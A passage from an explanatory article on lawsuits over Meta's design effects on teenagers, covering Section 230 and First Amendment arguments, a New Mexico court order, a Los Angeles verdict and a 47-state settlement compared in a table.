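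Meta argued that Section 230 barred the whole case. The judge disagreed because the state was suing over the effects of Meta's design rather than particular posts, much as a Massachusetts judge had reasoned about TikTok. He relied on three decisions from other courts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. In 2025, the Nevada Supreme Court allowed a claim that TikTok had knowingly designed addictive features for young users. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court allowed claims over the death of a ten-year-old to whom TikTok's algorithm had promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video.

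In *Anderson*, the court held that Section 230 did not apply to TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own expressive activity. But the First Amendment may protect that expression. A plaintiff who wants a ranking algorithm changed and uses this argument to get past Section 230 could therefore strengthen the company's First Amendment defense.

The Supreme Court has only partly settled whether a platform's ranking of posts counts as expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds solely to how users behave online. Meta's ranking has elements of both, since it predicts engagement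 but also demotes some posts under the company's rules.

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that requires parental consent before a platform gives a minor a personalised feed. It refused to strike down the feed rule as a whole, partly because the rule may be lawful for some algorithms and not others. But it blocked a provision that hid like counts from minors by default, which it regarded as restricting the content of speech. A year later the New Mexico judge reached almost the opposite result. He ordered like counts hidden because he considered them among the features least connected with content, but left the feed alone as one of the most connected. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind New Mexico's courts, but Meta could use this one in an appeal.

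Critics of these lawsuits argue that design cannot be separated from content. Very few teenagers would stay awake to scroll through an endless feed of dull posts, so in the critics' view the content holds their attention, and a court that restricts how a platform arranges posts is restricting an editorial choice. NetChoice also describes ranking as an editorial choice.

The arrangement of a feed can have an effect of its own, though the critics are right that a feed needs interesting posts to do this kind of harm. The experiments on X changed how angry people felt by reordering posts that were already in their feeds. The editorial argument is strongest against an order to show fewer videos about dieting, and much weaker against a limit on hours or notifications, because that limit applies whatever the posts are about.

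An order based on a harm metric would fall between these. It would not favour any subject or opinion, but reversing a ranking change would still alter which posts people see. The judge refused the state's requests partly because they would "directly alter and limit" how posts appear. A better metric would therefore resolve the vagueness he objected to, but the order might still conflict with his reading of federal law. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the ruling historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit what the state can do to protect children online, according to News From The States.

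### One target for results

Only one of the measures that New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered has a numerical target for results. Meta had to report within 30 days how well it detects new child sexual abuse material, and its detection rate must improve by at least 5% by the end of the five years.

This target binds Meta, but it measures how well the company finds illegal images, not how many children are abused. The judgment also leaves unclear whether the 5% improvement is relative or in percentage points. If Meta now detects 60 of every 100 new images, the target could be 63 or 65. To calculate its current detection rate, Meta must estimate how many images it misses. Meta also reports its own baseline, and a lower one would make the target easier to meet.

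The other measures require Meta to take certain steps, whether or not those steps help. If Meta stops notifications at night and teenagers sleep no better, it will still have complied. Meta must report to the court every six months on its progress in complying, but the judge did not require the reports to cover sleep, mood or late-night use. The fund includes $9 million for implementing and evaluating the services it pays for, not for evaluating the apps.

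The judge could have collected better evidence with little extra effort by having Meta introduce the 90-hour limit for a randomly chosen half of the state's teenagers first and for the rest three months later. Comparing the two groups during those three months would have shown whether the limit reduced late-night use, and a survey could have shown whether teenagers had moved to other apps.

He did help outside researchers by requiring Meta to keep its Content Library, which gives qualified researchers access to public posts. University oversight boards, instead of Meta, will decide who qualifies and which research has merit. But the library can't show which version of the app a teenager had, so researchers could not use it to test the effect of a ranking change.

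### The Los Angeles verdict and the states' settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided a different kind of case, brought by a young woman who said that using social media since childhood had damaged her mental health. It found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half as compensation for past injury and half as punitive damages. The verdict did not require either company to change its product. Many similar verdicts could eventually make a harmful design too expensive to keep, but they would not specify which feature to change or by how much.

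The state attorneys general obtained many more changes, but through a settlement rather than a ruling. Their trial against Meta began on 18 August 2026 in a federal court in California. Four states (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) went first as a test for the others, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). The parties settled in the second week. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion. Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion.

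New Mexico is not among the 47 states, so its teenagers would have different protections from those in most other states. The settlement terms in the table come mainly from *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026).

| Measure for under-18s | New Mexico order | Settlement with 47 states |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
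| Use at night | Allowed | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | None at night or in school hours, with exceptions | Blocked by default at night and in school hours |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Never shown |
| Ranking of posts | Unchanged | Option of a non-personalised feed |
| Checks on Meta | Its own reports every six months | Independent auditor |

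Two hours a day is about 60 hours a month, a third less than New Mexico allows, but parents can lift the daily limit. The night-time block is a more direct way to protect sleep than a monthly total. On ranking, the settlement goes only slightly further than the judge did. Teenagers have to opt in to a feed without profiling, and very few people chose the optional tools that TikTok and Instagram offered earlier.

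Unlike the New Mexico order, the settlement accounts for competition by making Meta's limits stricter if other platforms agree to similar terms. The default daily limit would then fall from two hours to one, and the night-time block would expand to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Fortune, 2026) estimates that the payment is about 1% of Meta's expected revenue over the next decade, and argues that verifying the redesign and its real-world effects matters more than the money.

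The states have better means of doing this than New Mexico. The auditor has broad access to Meta's information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The agreement also creates an independent research foundation, which Meta will supply with data from users who consent, according to CyberInsider. The foundation could study whether teenagers sleep more once the night-time block begins, although the users who consent may not be typical. The published terms set a target for Meta to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, but they set no targets for sleep, depression or compulsive use. Most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and night-time block initially last five.

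The settlement needs the court's approval, and Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico order. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the new safeguards. Its first compliance report is due on 31 December 2026. If Meta appeals and pays a bond, the five-year term pauses until the appeal ends.
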